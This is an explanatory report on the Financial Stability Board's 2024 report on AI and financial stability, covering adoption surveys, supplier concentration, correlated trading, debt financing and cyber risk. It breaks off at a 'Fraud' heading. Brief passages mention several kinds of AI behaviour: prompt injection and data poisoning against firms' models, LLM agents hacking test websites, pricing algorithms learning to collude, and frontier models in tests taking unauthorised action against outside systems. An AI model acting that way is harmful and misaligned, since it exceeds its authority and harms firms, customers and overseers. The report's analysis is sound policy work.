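# The Financial Stability Board's November 2024 Report on AI and Financial Stability

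## The report, its authors and its picture of AI use in finance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, such as central banks and market regulators, and of standard-setting bodies. Standard-setting bodies are international groups that each write rules for one part of finance. On 14 November 2024, the FSB published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The report examines how banks, insurers and investment firms use AI and how that use might spread one firm's trouble through the financial system. It concludes that AI could worsen existing weaknesses in finance, that current rules address many of those weaknesses, and that authorities have too little data on who uses AI, and for what, to judge the size of the danger.

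### The FSB and how it made the report

The leaders of the G20, a group of the world's major economies, set up the FSB in 2009 in response to the financial crisis. It brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, standard-setting bodies (such as the Basel Committee for banks and IOSCO for securities markets) and committees of central bank experts. It also keeps in touch with about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups, according to its press release *FSB assesses the financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2024).

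The FSB has no power to enforce its decisions, which, in its standard wording, "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations". A recommendation takes effect only where a national parliament or regulator turns it into a rule, and that can take a very long time. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors (Financial Stability Board, 2025), the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, noted that countries had still not fully implemented Basel III, the bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis.

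For the report, the FSB assessed its members' experience and initiatives, reviewed the existing literature and held a series of outreach meetings, including a joint roundtable in May 2024 with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The report uses the OECD's definition of AI. The FSB lists no new survey of firms among its methods, and the adoption figures it cites come from other sources. Some of its broader statements are based only on conversations. For example, it inferred from discussions with industry and authorities that AI adoption had "increased considerably" since 2017.

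The 2024 report uses 2017 as its baseline because the FSB had covered the subject once before, in a November 2017 report on AI and machine learning (software that learns rules from data). That report grouped the uses of AI into dealing with customers, running operations, trading and managing portfolios, complying with regulation, and supervising firms. The FSB kept roughly the same categories in 2024. The big addition was generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code, usually in answer to a prompt. Most people first encountered it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

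The FSB submitted the report to the G20 for the Rio de Janeiro summit of 18 and 19 November 2024. Klaas Knot, the FSB's chair at the time, described it as the board's "latest report delivered to this meeting" in a letter to G20 leaders on 15 November (Financial Stability Board, 2024). A follow-up report in October 2025 covered how authorities can monitor AI adoption, and in a June 2026 consultation the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI.

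### What the FSB means by a vulnerability

The FSB defines financial stability as the financial system's capacity to absorb shocks without disruptions severe enough to harm the real economy. It defines a vulnerability as a property of the system that reflects built-up imbalances, may make a shock more likely, and can turn a shock into a disruption of the system. Both definitions come from the framework for monitoring markets that the FSB adopted in 2021.

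The difference between a shock and a vulnerability matters throughout the report. Suppose fifty banks run their fraud checks on one cloud company's machines. Their shared dependence is a vulnerability even when nothing goes wrong, and a software fault that stops the machines for a day is a shock. The FSB can therefore identify a vulnerability without citing any accident. This is reasonable, since surveillance is meant to allow action before an accident, but it also makes the claims hard to refute.

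Four vulnerabilities stood out to the FSB for their potential to increase systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads through the financial system as a whole and does not stay with one firm:

- Third-party dependency and service-provider concentration: firms rely on outside suppliers of chips, cloud computing, data or models, and many of them rely on the same few.
- Market correlation: firms trade, lend or price alike because they use similar models or data.
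- Cyber attacks, which AI could make more frequent and more damaging.
- Model risk: the risk of loss from a model that is wrong, misused or poorly understood. The FSB groups this with poor data and weak governance.

It then added fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that do not work as intended or within the law.

The FSB judges the importance of a dependency by whether AI becomes a critical service, meaning one whose failure could seriously impair a firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. A system that approves loans might be critical, unlike a chatbot that drafts emails. The FSB acknowledged that it could not tell how central AI was to the core business of the firms that used it.

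### Why firms took up AI, and for what

The FSB divided the causes of AI adoption into supply (what technology makes possible) and demand (what firms want), and thought supply had changed far more since 2017.

The main change in software was the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models (LLMs). Older language software turned each word into a list of numbers that represented its meaning. This works badly for a word like "interest", which can mean attention or the price of a loan. A transformer uses an attention mechanism to relate each word to the others in the passage, so it can use context to determine which meaning applies. It also encodes each word's position and processes the words in parallel instead of one at a time, which makes it more efficient than older designs. Financial firms can therefore use contracts, complaints and recordings of earnings calls as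 data, and their staff can give a computer instructions in ordinary language.

Graphics processing units, chips suited to mass calculation, lowered the cost of running such models, and cloud companies let firms rent them. In a 2019 survey that the FSB cites, 70% of financial firms were still at the trial stage with cloud computing; in a 2021 survey of 1,300 firms, 83% had adopted it in some form. The second survey came from Google, which sells cloud services, and the Harris Poll, so the increase deserves some caution. Pre-trained models mattered at least as much. Training an LLM from scratch costs more than most financial firms can justify, but a bank can adapt a finished model with its own data. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the sector's investment in AI systems could grow from $166 billion in 2023 to $400 billion by 2027. The FSB expected a shortage of skilled staff to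 hold some firms back.

On the demand side, the FSB found the same three motives for adopting AI as in 2017. Firms hope to profit, mostly through cheaper processes, better-targeted products and better predictions of who will fail to repay. They want to comply with growing regulation at lower cost. They also fear falling behind competitors, which the FSB considered perhaps the strongest motive. It warned that firms in a hurry may deploy systems without adequate tests or safeguards.

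Most uses in 2024 were internal. Firms used AI to search and summarise documents, write code, estimate how an options portfolio would behave in a volatile market, and look for fraud, money laundering and sanctions evasion. Some were exploring its use in calculating how much capital regulators require them to hold, though the difficulty of explaining a model's results was an obstacle. Uses closer to customers and markets included credit scoring for people with little borrowing history, insurance pricing, chatbots, and software that gauges market mood from company filings. But the FSB did not see many uses that earned new revenue. Industry contacts told it that many firms preferred simpler models they could interpret, and "co-pilot" tools that support human decisions instead of replacing them. Supervisors were also adopting AI as part of SupTech, the technology they use in their own work. In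 one 2023 survey, 59% of authorities used some form of SupTech.

The FSB suggests that generative AI could help small firms adopt older kinds of AI, such as fraud detectors and credit models. These firms have long lacked the engineers to build such tools, but generative AI could write much of the code. Counting chatbots may therefore understate generative AI's effect on adoption.

### What the surveys counted

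For figures on AI use, the FSB relied on surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms. The share of respondents using machine learning rose from 67% in 2019 to 72% in 2022. The FSB acknowledged that the surveys were voluntary, that 63% of firms did not respond to the first and 58% did not respond to the second, and that the final sample skewed towards large firms.

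These weaknesses look worse in the original documents. The 2019 survey went to almost 300 firms and drew 106 responses, as Connolly reported in *Bank of England finds two-thirds of industry using machine learning*. The next survey, the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), went to 168 firms, of which 71 answered, none of them a small fintech firm or start-up. The 72% figure therefore represents 51 firms. The share among all the firms asked would be 30% if none of the 97 firms that didn't answer had any machine learning, and 88% if all of them did. The five-point rise is even weaker evidence, because chance alone would commonly produce a gap of about seven points between two random samples of this size, and the Bank warned that the two samples differed in composition.

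The FSB's best series on adoption also did not cover the technology that had prompted the FSB to return to the subject. The Bank published the 2022 results that October, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

The FSB also cited very different figures from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asked firms across the economy about five technologies related to AI, including machine learning and voice recognition. By June 2024, only 4.7% of firms used any of the five to produce goods or services. The rate in finance was higher, but below 6.7%.

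The British survey found 72% and the American one less than 7% mostly because they count different things. The Census Bureau surveys the whole economy and counts a three-person insurance agency and a giant bank as one firm each, and small firms vastly outnumber large ones. The British sample leaned towards larger firms. The FCA sent the 2022 questionnaire to a representative list of firms from the sectors it covers, but only 21% of them answered, against 70% of the firms that the Bank of England approached. The Bank had also added a few small firms because it considered them advanced in machine learning. The American survey asks about AI used in producing goods and services, so a bank that uses AI only to summarise internal documents could fairly answer no, and most of the AI was in internal work. The British survey included firms that were still developing an application. Firms with something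 to report also have more reason to fill in a voluntary form. The FSB also suspected that competition pushes firms to be seen adopting AI whether or not they use it much.

Later British data make it possible to check part of this explanation within a single country. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (July 2026) reports a government survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, against 16% across the economy. The regulators' survey had found about 75%. In the government survey, larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Firm size therefore accounts for a good part of the gap but probably not all of it, since doubling 21% gives only 42%. Estate agents in the government survey and self-selection in the regulators' survey plausibly explain much of the rest.

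For the FSB's purpose, the skew towards large firms is less of a defect than it looks, because a systems failure at a big bank has a noticeable effect on the economy, unlike one at a small broker. Neither kind of survey measures well how much firms that use AI depend on it.

The regulators' next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), appeared on 21 November 2024, one week after the FSB's report. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75% already used AI and a further 10% planned to within three years. The Bank also split the 2022 figure of 72% into 58% that used the technology and 14% that planned to. The like-for-like rise in use was therefore from 58% to 75%, a much larger change than the FSB could report. Among insurers, 95% used AI, as did 94% of international banks. The median firm had nine uses for AI, while large international banks had 49.

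Firms rated 62% of these uses as low in importance to their business and 16% as high. Automated decision-making played some part in 55% of uses, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, made up 17% of uses. The importance ratings are the firms' own opinions, and 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

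The fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that adoption had reached 86%. Berchem (2026) wrote in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that the survey ran until 31 July and that all firms were invited to respond. The open invitation leaves plenty of room for self-selection. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying the Financial Times, put the number of complete responses at about 100 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

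| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulators, 2019 | 106 firms | Using machine learning | 67% | Bank of England |
| UK regulators, 2022 | 71 firms | Using or developing machine learning | 72% | Bank of England |
| US Census Bureau, June 2024 | Firms across the economy | AI in producing goods and services | 4.7% overall, under 6.7% in finance | FSB |
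| UK regulators, 2024 | 118 firms | Already using AI | 75% | Bank of England |
| UK government, early 2025 | Firms across the economy | Having adopted AI | 16% overall, 21% in finance and real estate | *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* |
| UK regulators, 2026 | About 100 firms | Adoption of AI | 86% | Jakubowski |

### Which statements have dated

The FSB described AI use in finance as mainly internal. In November 2025, *AI and Financial Stability* (Oezcan, 2025), by a member of the FSB's secretariat, still described most adoption as back-office work, with customer-facing use rising.

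The report's description of generative AI has dated faster. The FSB wrote that many firms appeared to take a cautious approach to the technology. In June 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the FSB's secretariat, repeated in *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) that firms were "cautiously experimenting". By April 2026 the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance no longer considered AI "a peripheral experiment" in finance, as it wrote in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). In the 2026 UK survey, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

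Firms are still cautious, but their concern has shifted from whether to use AI to how much to let it decide. Only 2% of the respondents gave their agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the coming year, according to 凤凰网. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not allow AI to make trading decisions on its own. The FSB had allowed for such a shift, warning that easy access and competition could speed up deployment.

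The FSB wrote, in a box on how the models work, that they "do not truly understand the content they generate", because their output comes from a stochastic process, one with an element of chance. No sentence in the report has dated worse, and the argument was weak even in 2024. A model may pick each word partly by chance, but that tells us little about the computation that set the odds. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, but a supervisor needs to know what the systems can do, and anyone who took the sentence as a limit on that would now be badly wrong. In August 2026, the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) warned of frontier models, the most advanced of the day, with "increasingly sophisticated autonomy and problem-solving abilities".

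## Market analysis and theory: shared suppliers and similar behaviour

The FSB's argument for two of its four vulnerabilities, dependence on shared suppliers and market correlation, rests mainly on reasoning about market structure. The FSB cited no case in which an AI supplier's failure, or the use of many similar models, had disrupted the financial system. The argument about suppliers is better supported, because suppliers can be counted, while it is very hard to find out why two firms made the same trade.

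### From chips to models

A bank that uses an LLM depends on a chain of other companies. Cloud companies buy specialised chips and rent out time on them. Model developers buy or rent such chips to train their models on huge collections of text. They then deliver the models through their own apps, a cloud company, or public repositories from which anyone can download them. The bank may deal with only one of these companies. For example, it may buy a fraud detector from a small vendor that runs it on a large company's cloud, which uses another company's chips.

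The FSB found concentration greatest in hardware, where a few firms dominate the design and manufacture of graphics processing units. It considered model training the most competitive part of the supply chain, since several firms were training LLMs that could compete with the leading ones. Cloud computing fell in between. Many financial firms reach LLMs through a cloud company because the firms have already vetted its security, can rent chips there, and can use some of the best closed models without sending their queries to the developer. But one large institution told the FSB's May 2024 roundtable that it ran small language models on its own chips.

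The data market is also consolidating. The large financial data vendors have bought smaller competitors, and many firms use the vendors' data in their forecasting models. The FSB thought some concentration was hard to avoid anywhere in the supply chain, because AI services have increasing returns to scale, so a supplier's cost per customer falls as it gains customers.

Several factors could reduce the number of LLM suppliers. Training a large model takes a lot of money and skill, and a firm that has built its systems around one model must pay to switch to another. Chips are scarce, which favours companies that already own them. Large technology firms have invested heavily in leading AI labs, and some sell products at several stages of the AI supply chain, which economists call vertical integration. Customers may also prefer a single general model that handles text, images and sound, which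 few companies could afford to train.

Other forces could bring in more suppliers. Open models made up 66% of newly released foundation models in 2023, up from 33% in 2021. New chip makers could enter the market, and demand for specialised models could leave room for small developers. A more efficient design would also lower the cost of entry. In a transformer, computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a document ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation. The FSB pointed to a newer design, Mamba, which would need only about ten times as much.

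Almost a year after the November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) included a case study of the generative AI supply chain. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers it learned in training. In July 2025, six of the top 25 models on LMArena, a public ranking, had open-source licences, though proprietary models still had more users. The FSB saw early, modest signs of competition in chips.

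Vertical integration had increased. Technology companies were bundling chips, cloud services and models, and some bundles came with prices or conditions that discouraged customers from using a rival's products. The FSB was unsure how "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps, would affect competition. They need less upfront investment if they build on an existing model, which should attract competitors. But they cost more to run, which favours companies with plenty of computing power.

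Open-weight models free a bank from dependence on one developer, but a bank that runs them on rented machines still depends on the same few cloud companies and chip makers.

British data suggest that dependence on outside suppliers is growing even for models, the most competitive part of the AI supply chain. According to the FSB's summary of the UK regulators' surveys, outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18%, and the top three cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of the cloud providers named. Different firms answered the two surveys, and the increase partly reflects a new kind of product, because ChatGPT was released between them. Still, the figures show that financial firms may buy from only a few developers even when the market has many capable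 ones. The Swiss financial regulator found that many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside providers for AI.

### When a shared supplier threatens the system

The FSB's test of systemic relevance has three parts: how widely financial firms use a service, how critical it is to them, and how easily they can replace it. Concentration alone therefore doesn't make a supplier dangerous. Every bank might use the same email chatbot without depending on it, and a lender could have a critical credit model that is easy to replace with last year's version. The danger is greatest when a service is widely used, critical and hard to replace, because if it fails, many firms lose something essential at once and have no ready substitute.

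The test also shows why the most concentrated link may not be the most dangerous. If a chip designer went out of business, the chips in data centres would keep running, and banks would probably have months to adjust. A cloud outage, or a cyber attack on a cloud company, could stop banks' services within minutes. The FSB ranked the links by concentration and did not compare how quickly a failure in each would affect financial firms.

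Firms could lose money if they were unable to serve customers, or if their tools for managing risk or detecting intruders failed. The FSB also raised the possibility that many firms could come to rely on the same few AI coding tools to maintain the software behind payments, loans and insurance claims. A firm might then depend on an AI supplier for a critical operation that doesn't itself use AI.

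A large supplier may, however, be better at security and recovery than a bank on its own, and the FSB acknowledged that working closely with one can make a firm more resilient. In 2025 it added that using too many suppliers can also cause problems, because the resulting systems are hard to manage. Many countries already require firms to check their suppliers, keep lists of them and reassess the risks. These rules work less well for open-source software and freely downloaded models, which often come with no contract and little recourse if something breaks.

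The case was weakest in 2025 on whether firms relied on AI for critical functions. The FSB reported that generative AI had so far seen "apparently limited use for critical functions". In the 2024 British survey, firms rated only about 16% of AI uses implemented by third parties as highly important, the same share as for AI uses in general, and 12% of foundation model uses. These ratings could be too low, because a firm may not realise how much it needs a service until the service stops.

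Criticality can also change fastest of the conditions, since a firm can move a tool from drafting to lending much sooner than anyone can build a rival chip industry. Officials became more worried in 2026. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the amplifiers of operational risk. That August, the FSB's chair told firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or a shared technology at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

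### How firms could come to act alike

Shared suppliers can also cause problems when their services work properly, because they can lead to market correlation. The FSB described four ways firms could end up with similar models or data.

Firms may copy each other's choices, which economists call herding, because a manager who loses money is easier to forgive if everyone else used the same tool. Network effects may also draw firms to the same supplier, since its model may improve as more customers use it. In addition, only a few models or data sets may be good enough to use, so concentration among suppliers makes their customers' behaviour more correlated. Finally, developers may not disclose their training data, and firms can do little about this. Two firms can then choose different models and believe they have diversified, without ever learning that both were trained on the same text.

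LLMs seem especially prone to similar behaviour because most share the transformer design, and developers trained many of them partly on the same copies of the public web. A bank that adapts a model still shares its core with the model's other users. The overlap could grow as the web fills with AI-generated text and developers train new models on it.

If many funds' models produce sell signals from the same piece of news, the funds' selling lowers prices. This can push other funds past their risk limits, so they sell too. Investors who would normally buy at the lower price may stay away because they use similar models. The result may be a flash crash, which is a very sudden drop in prices, or a liquidity crunch, in which sellers can't find buyers without accepting a much lower price. This can happen without collusion between the models, though some pricing algorithms have learned to collude.

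Correlated behaviour also matters outside trading. Lenders with similar credit models may all refuse the same borrowers, and a shock could then affect a whole group of firms in the same way at the same time. Automation would speed up such reactions. Some companies have partly automated their cash management, and software that reacts to news about a bank could move their deposits out within moments, at any hour. As a safety measure, firms often have a "kill switch" that turns off an automated system, but if many firms use theirs at once, much of the trading in a market could disappear when it is most needed.

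This calculation, which is not from the FSB's report, illustrates why modest similarity matters. Suppose 100 firms of equal size each make a trade that varies randomly, with standard deviation s (a measure of how far it typically is from its average). Let r be the correlation between any two firms' trades, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. The variance of the average trade, which is the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of the 100 firms' own variances (s² each) and the 9,900 covariances between different firms (rs² each), divided by 100². This equals s²(1/100 + 0.99r), so the standard deviation is s√(1/100 + 0.99r). The table adds a market of 1,000 firms for comparison.

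| Correlation between any two firms | Standard deviation of the average, 100 firms | Standard deviation of the average, 1,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10s | 0.03s |
| 0.1 | 0.33s | 0.32s |
| 0.5 | 0.71s | 0.71s |

When the firms act independently, most of their buying and selling cancels out. A correlation of just 0.1 between their trades more than triples the swing in the average. Having ten times as many firms barely reduces that swing, so a market with many participants is not necessarily diverse.

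The effect of an increase in r depends heavily on its starting value, however. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the swing by only about 9%. Traders already read the same news and often use similar risk models, so the real correlation was well above zero before AI, and AI's contribution may be smaller than the jump between the first two rows suggests. The formula also treats r as fixed, although correlations tend to rise in a crisis, and it leaves out price changes, which depend on how many buyers are waiting.

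### The case against, and what experiments add

The FSB gave several reasons why AI might not make markets more correlated. AI could help firms tailor strategies to their own clients, which would make behaviour more diverse, and it could make investing easier for newcomers, who might behave differently from professionals. If firms mostly use LLMs to draft documents, train employees and look things up, the effect on markets should be minimal. Exchanges also already have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a very large price move.

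The point about limited uses still held in 2026, when few British firms expected AI agents to execute trades within the following year. But a model can affect trades that a human makes. The FSB cited a 2024 working paper in which Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices changed when ChatGPT was unavailable. This suggests that some investors were already trading with its help, but it doesn't show that they were trading alike.

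Circuit breakers are a more limited defence. They give people time to think, but the models may still favour selling when trading resumes. They also do nothing about correlated lending decisions or deposit withdrawals.

Danielsson and Uthemann, in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), give a reason to doubt that tailored strategies would be enough. When a shock hits, a financial firm must decide whether to stay in the market or run, by selling risky assets and cutting lending. The first firms to sell get the best prices and the last may go bankrupt, so running becomes more attractive the more others do it. AI helps firms make this decision very quickly. Their systems may buy and steady the market after a mild shock, but after a severe one they may all run, and a crisis that once took days could take minutes or hours. Firms with different models could still run together, because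 they face the same incentives. This argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how likely such a run is, but it is consistent with the FSB's case that AI might calm markets in ordinary times and worsen periods of severe stress.

An experiment by Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee offers some reassurance about copying. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), they had LLMs play a classic laboratory game in which each trader receives a private signal about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The models relied mainly on their own signals and followed the crowd less than human players had. But when the economists explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd where that was the best strategy.

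The game tests imitation, which is only one of the ways the FSB thinks AI could lead traders to act alike. Each trader in the game gets a separate signal, but much of the FSB's concern is that real firms' signals won't be separate because their models share data. Traders who have all learned from the same source can sell together without ever looking at one another.

In October 2025 the FSB wrote that there was "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affected market outcomes. This is only weakly reassuring, because few authorities were collecting data that could reveal such correlations. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has a good estimate of how large its effect is.

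### Longer-term effects and the debt behind AI

The FSB was much less certain about slower changes, such as AI's effect on competition among financial firms. Large firms with money and data will benefit most if the most valuable AI systems are custom-built, but small firms could catch up if cheap, ready-made tools provide most of the value. The FSB had called the outcome ambiguous in 2017 and saw no clear evidence either way in 2024.

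AI could also change wages, inflation and interest rates. Earlier technologies mostly automated routine tasks, but generative AI can do some of the work of highly skilled people. If many of these people lost income, more borrowers would fall behind on their loans in ways lenders did not expect. This could be a serious problem for a bank that uses a professional salary as a sign of safety in its credit models.

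The concern about energy is that financial firms that depend on AI also depend on its electricity supply. The FSB put AI's share of global energy consumption at about 1%. This was probably too high, because estimates near 1% at the time were for all data centres' share of global electricity use, and electricity is only part of energy use. The general argument was still sound, and the FSB correctly expected that answering users' requests might come to need more energy than training models.

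The 2024 report did not discuss how companies would pay for these chips and data centres. By November 2026, this financing had become one of the FSB's main concerns about AI. After its plenary meeting in Basel on 16 and 17 November, the FSB warned of a surge in debt to fund AI investment, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). If AI companies' valuations or revenues fall short of expectations, borrowers could struggle to repay and some could default. A year earlier, the FSB's statement from its Riyadh meeting had focused on the high prices of AI-related securities. The change matters because a fall in share prices mainly hurts shareholders, while a default passes losses on to lenders, who may have borrowed money themselves.

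Unlike the other channels, this one doesn't require financial firms to use AI, because a bank or insurer that uses none can still lose money on a data centre. Some of the lending comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. AI companies accounted for more than a third of private credit deals in 2025, according to PulseAugur's *Global watchdog warns private credit fueling AI boom risks sizeable losses*. That figure needs some caution because the source is a machine-written summary of an FSB warning. According to the same summary, the investments could go wrong if there is too little electricity for the data centres or if there are more data centres than AI companies need.

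Close financial ties among AI companies make the danger harder to judge. The European Central Bank warned that "circular financing" obscures the real demand for AI. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI lab that uses the money to buy its chips. The chip maker's sales rise, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If one company in such a circle gets into trouble, the others could lose an investment and a customer at the same time. The FSB chair's August 2026 letter raised a similar concern about AI-related cross-investment, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks*. The FSB also warned that borrowing by investors, high valuations and optimism about AI could amplify a market correction.

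Debt could make the problem of shared suppliers worse too. Large technology companies that sell cloud services and models to banks also borrow in the bond market. The strongest could probably absorb a bad investment, but a weaker supplier might default on its debt and cut back its services at the same time. A bank that had lent to that supplier and built systems on its models could then lose money on the loan while its systems were disrupted.

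## Incidents and experiments: cyber attacks, fraud, disinformation and misaligned systems

The FSB could draw on real incidents and experiments for cyber attacks, fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI systems. By November 2024, criminals were using generative AI to deceive people, a fake picture had apparently moved share prices, and researchers had seen simple algorithms learn to keep prices high. These were all small in scale, so an important question is whether similar events could become large enough to affect the whole financial system.

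### How AI adds to cyber risk

The FSB expected generative AI to let less skilled people attempt attacks, speed up the development of malicious software, and help attackers impersonate someone the victim trusts. It also cited *LLM agents can autonomously hack websites* (2024), in which Fang and colleagues gave language models tools and had them try to hack 15 deliberately insecure test websites. The best system, which used GPT-4, broke into 11 of them within five attempts. All the open models they tried failed.

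A firm's own AI also gives attackers more targets. They can tamper with a model or the data it learns from so that it later malfunctions. They can also give a deployed model instructions that make it reveal confidential information. A bank that connects a chatbot to its customer records, for example, creates another route to those records. Banks can limit this danger by being careful with their own AI, but better-equipped attackers threaten even banks that don't use AI.

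Most attacks on financial firms cost money but don't harm the wider financial system. The FSB thought an attack could harm financial stability if it hit a payment system, a central bank, a critical supplier or another service that is hard to replace. For example, if an attack stopped a large payment system, banks would not know whether the money they expected that day would arrive, so they would hold on to their cash. Firms that rely on borrowing from them would then run short, and some might have to sell assets quickly, which would push prices down.

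A cyber attack could do as much damage by undermining confidence as by causing an outage. Britain's 2026 National Risk Register, as Martin described it, includes a scenario in which attackers overwrite the data on the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money even from sound banks.

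### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The FSB judged that attackers might benefit more than defenders in the near term, because financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and criminals probably don't observe the same limits. It also cited a survey of central bank security specialists in the Global Cyber Resilience Group, most of whom thought generative AI would bring more benefits than risks to cyber security. AI can spot unusual activity, examine suspicious code and speed up the response to an attack.

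These views are compatible if the benefits take longer to arrive. Central banks can also afford better defences than small lenders can, so their experts may be unusually optimistic. The survey recorded opinions from before AI models could do much of this work, and better evidence was available by 2026.

In May 2026 the UK finance ministry, the Bank of England and the FCA said that frontier models' cyber capabilities already exceeded a skilled practitioner's, at higher speed and lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, announced that it had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. It agreed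 with the FSB's 2024 judgement that attackers would benefit first, and expected the defensive benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years.

The ESRB's main reason was time. Researchers who find a software flaw often give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours, according to the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026). Defenders still have to test each fix (a "patch") before installing it, because a bad patch can stop a bank's systems.

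A surge in newly discovered software flaws could therefore cause disruption without any attack, because the patches that fix them sometimes break other things. Suppose, for illustration, that one patch in a thousand breaks an important service. A bank that installs 200 patches a year would expect one failure every five years, while a bank that installs 2,000 would expect two a year. If the bank tested less thoroughly to keep up, a larger share of patches would fail. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor and the FSB's chair, made the same argument in July 2026. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (Bailey, 2026), he told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that a much larger volume of patches could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use. By late May, Anthropic had reported 23,019 candidate flaws that its Mythos model found in open-source software.

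Bailey's letter also gives the most careful account of the evidence's limits. Frontier models had planned and carried out attacks by themselves in test environments, but this did not show that they could reliably defeat well-defended real targets. They still struggled to operate persistently and covertly in harder conditions, they were expensive to run at scale, and only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions. So far, people seemed to have used them mostly to find and fix flaws. Bailey did not expect these limits to last, since models had repeatedly advanced faster than many experts had predicted.

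Some of these limits weakened within two months. In early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that, with suitable tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. OpenAI also said it had strengthened its protections against misuse.

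The FSB's 2024 judgement about what attackers could do has therefore held up well, but there is much less evidence of actual harm. At the start of September 2026, Martin reported more patches from companies such as Microsoft but no widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Neither Bailey's July letter nor the ESRB's warning cites an AI-enabled attack that disrupted the financial system.

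### The August 2026 letter

The 2024 report listed cyber risk as one of four main vulnerabilities but did not rank them. In a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors dated 28 August 2026, Bailey called the potential effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. His previous two letters had focused instead on subjects such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*.

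Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, reported that Bailey warned in the letter that increasingly capable frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of cyber attacks, which could undermine confidence across the financial system because so many firms depend on a few technology suppliers. Bailey also had recent incidents to consider, in which models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had taken unauthorised action against outside organisations' systems. These incidents are good evidence that the capability exists, but little evidence of how well a large bank would withstand it.

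Bailey asked financial firms, market infrastructures and technology providers to get better at finding and fixing flaws, and to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once. He also said they should be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning onto machines with no software left on them. This is demanding because a bank that keeps backups may still lose the software it needs to read them. Bailey also stressed the resilience of suppliers, because a bank can't rebuild a cloud company's systems.

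Many countries had no procedures for managing the development and release of advanced AI models, and Bailey asked them to make safe release a priority. The FSB has little influence over this because the financial authorities it coordinates don't decide when an AI company may release a model.

Restricting access also hinders defenders. The US government had tightly controlled the release of Mythos and at one point limited it to US nationals, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). These limits may keep criminals from using a powerful tool, but they also prevent a French bank from using it to check its own software. The ESRB wanted the EU to have adequate access for this reason. The FSB was studying how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence.

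The FSB published draft guidance that June for firms that adopt AI. It stated that it had not developed the guidance to address the recent risks from frontier models, although parts of it would help. Basar (2026) reported in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* that AI was still among the main risks in Bailey's October letter. In November, according to 日本時事新聞, the FSB's members discussed whether to update its earlier work on AI to reflect the latest models.

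### Fraud

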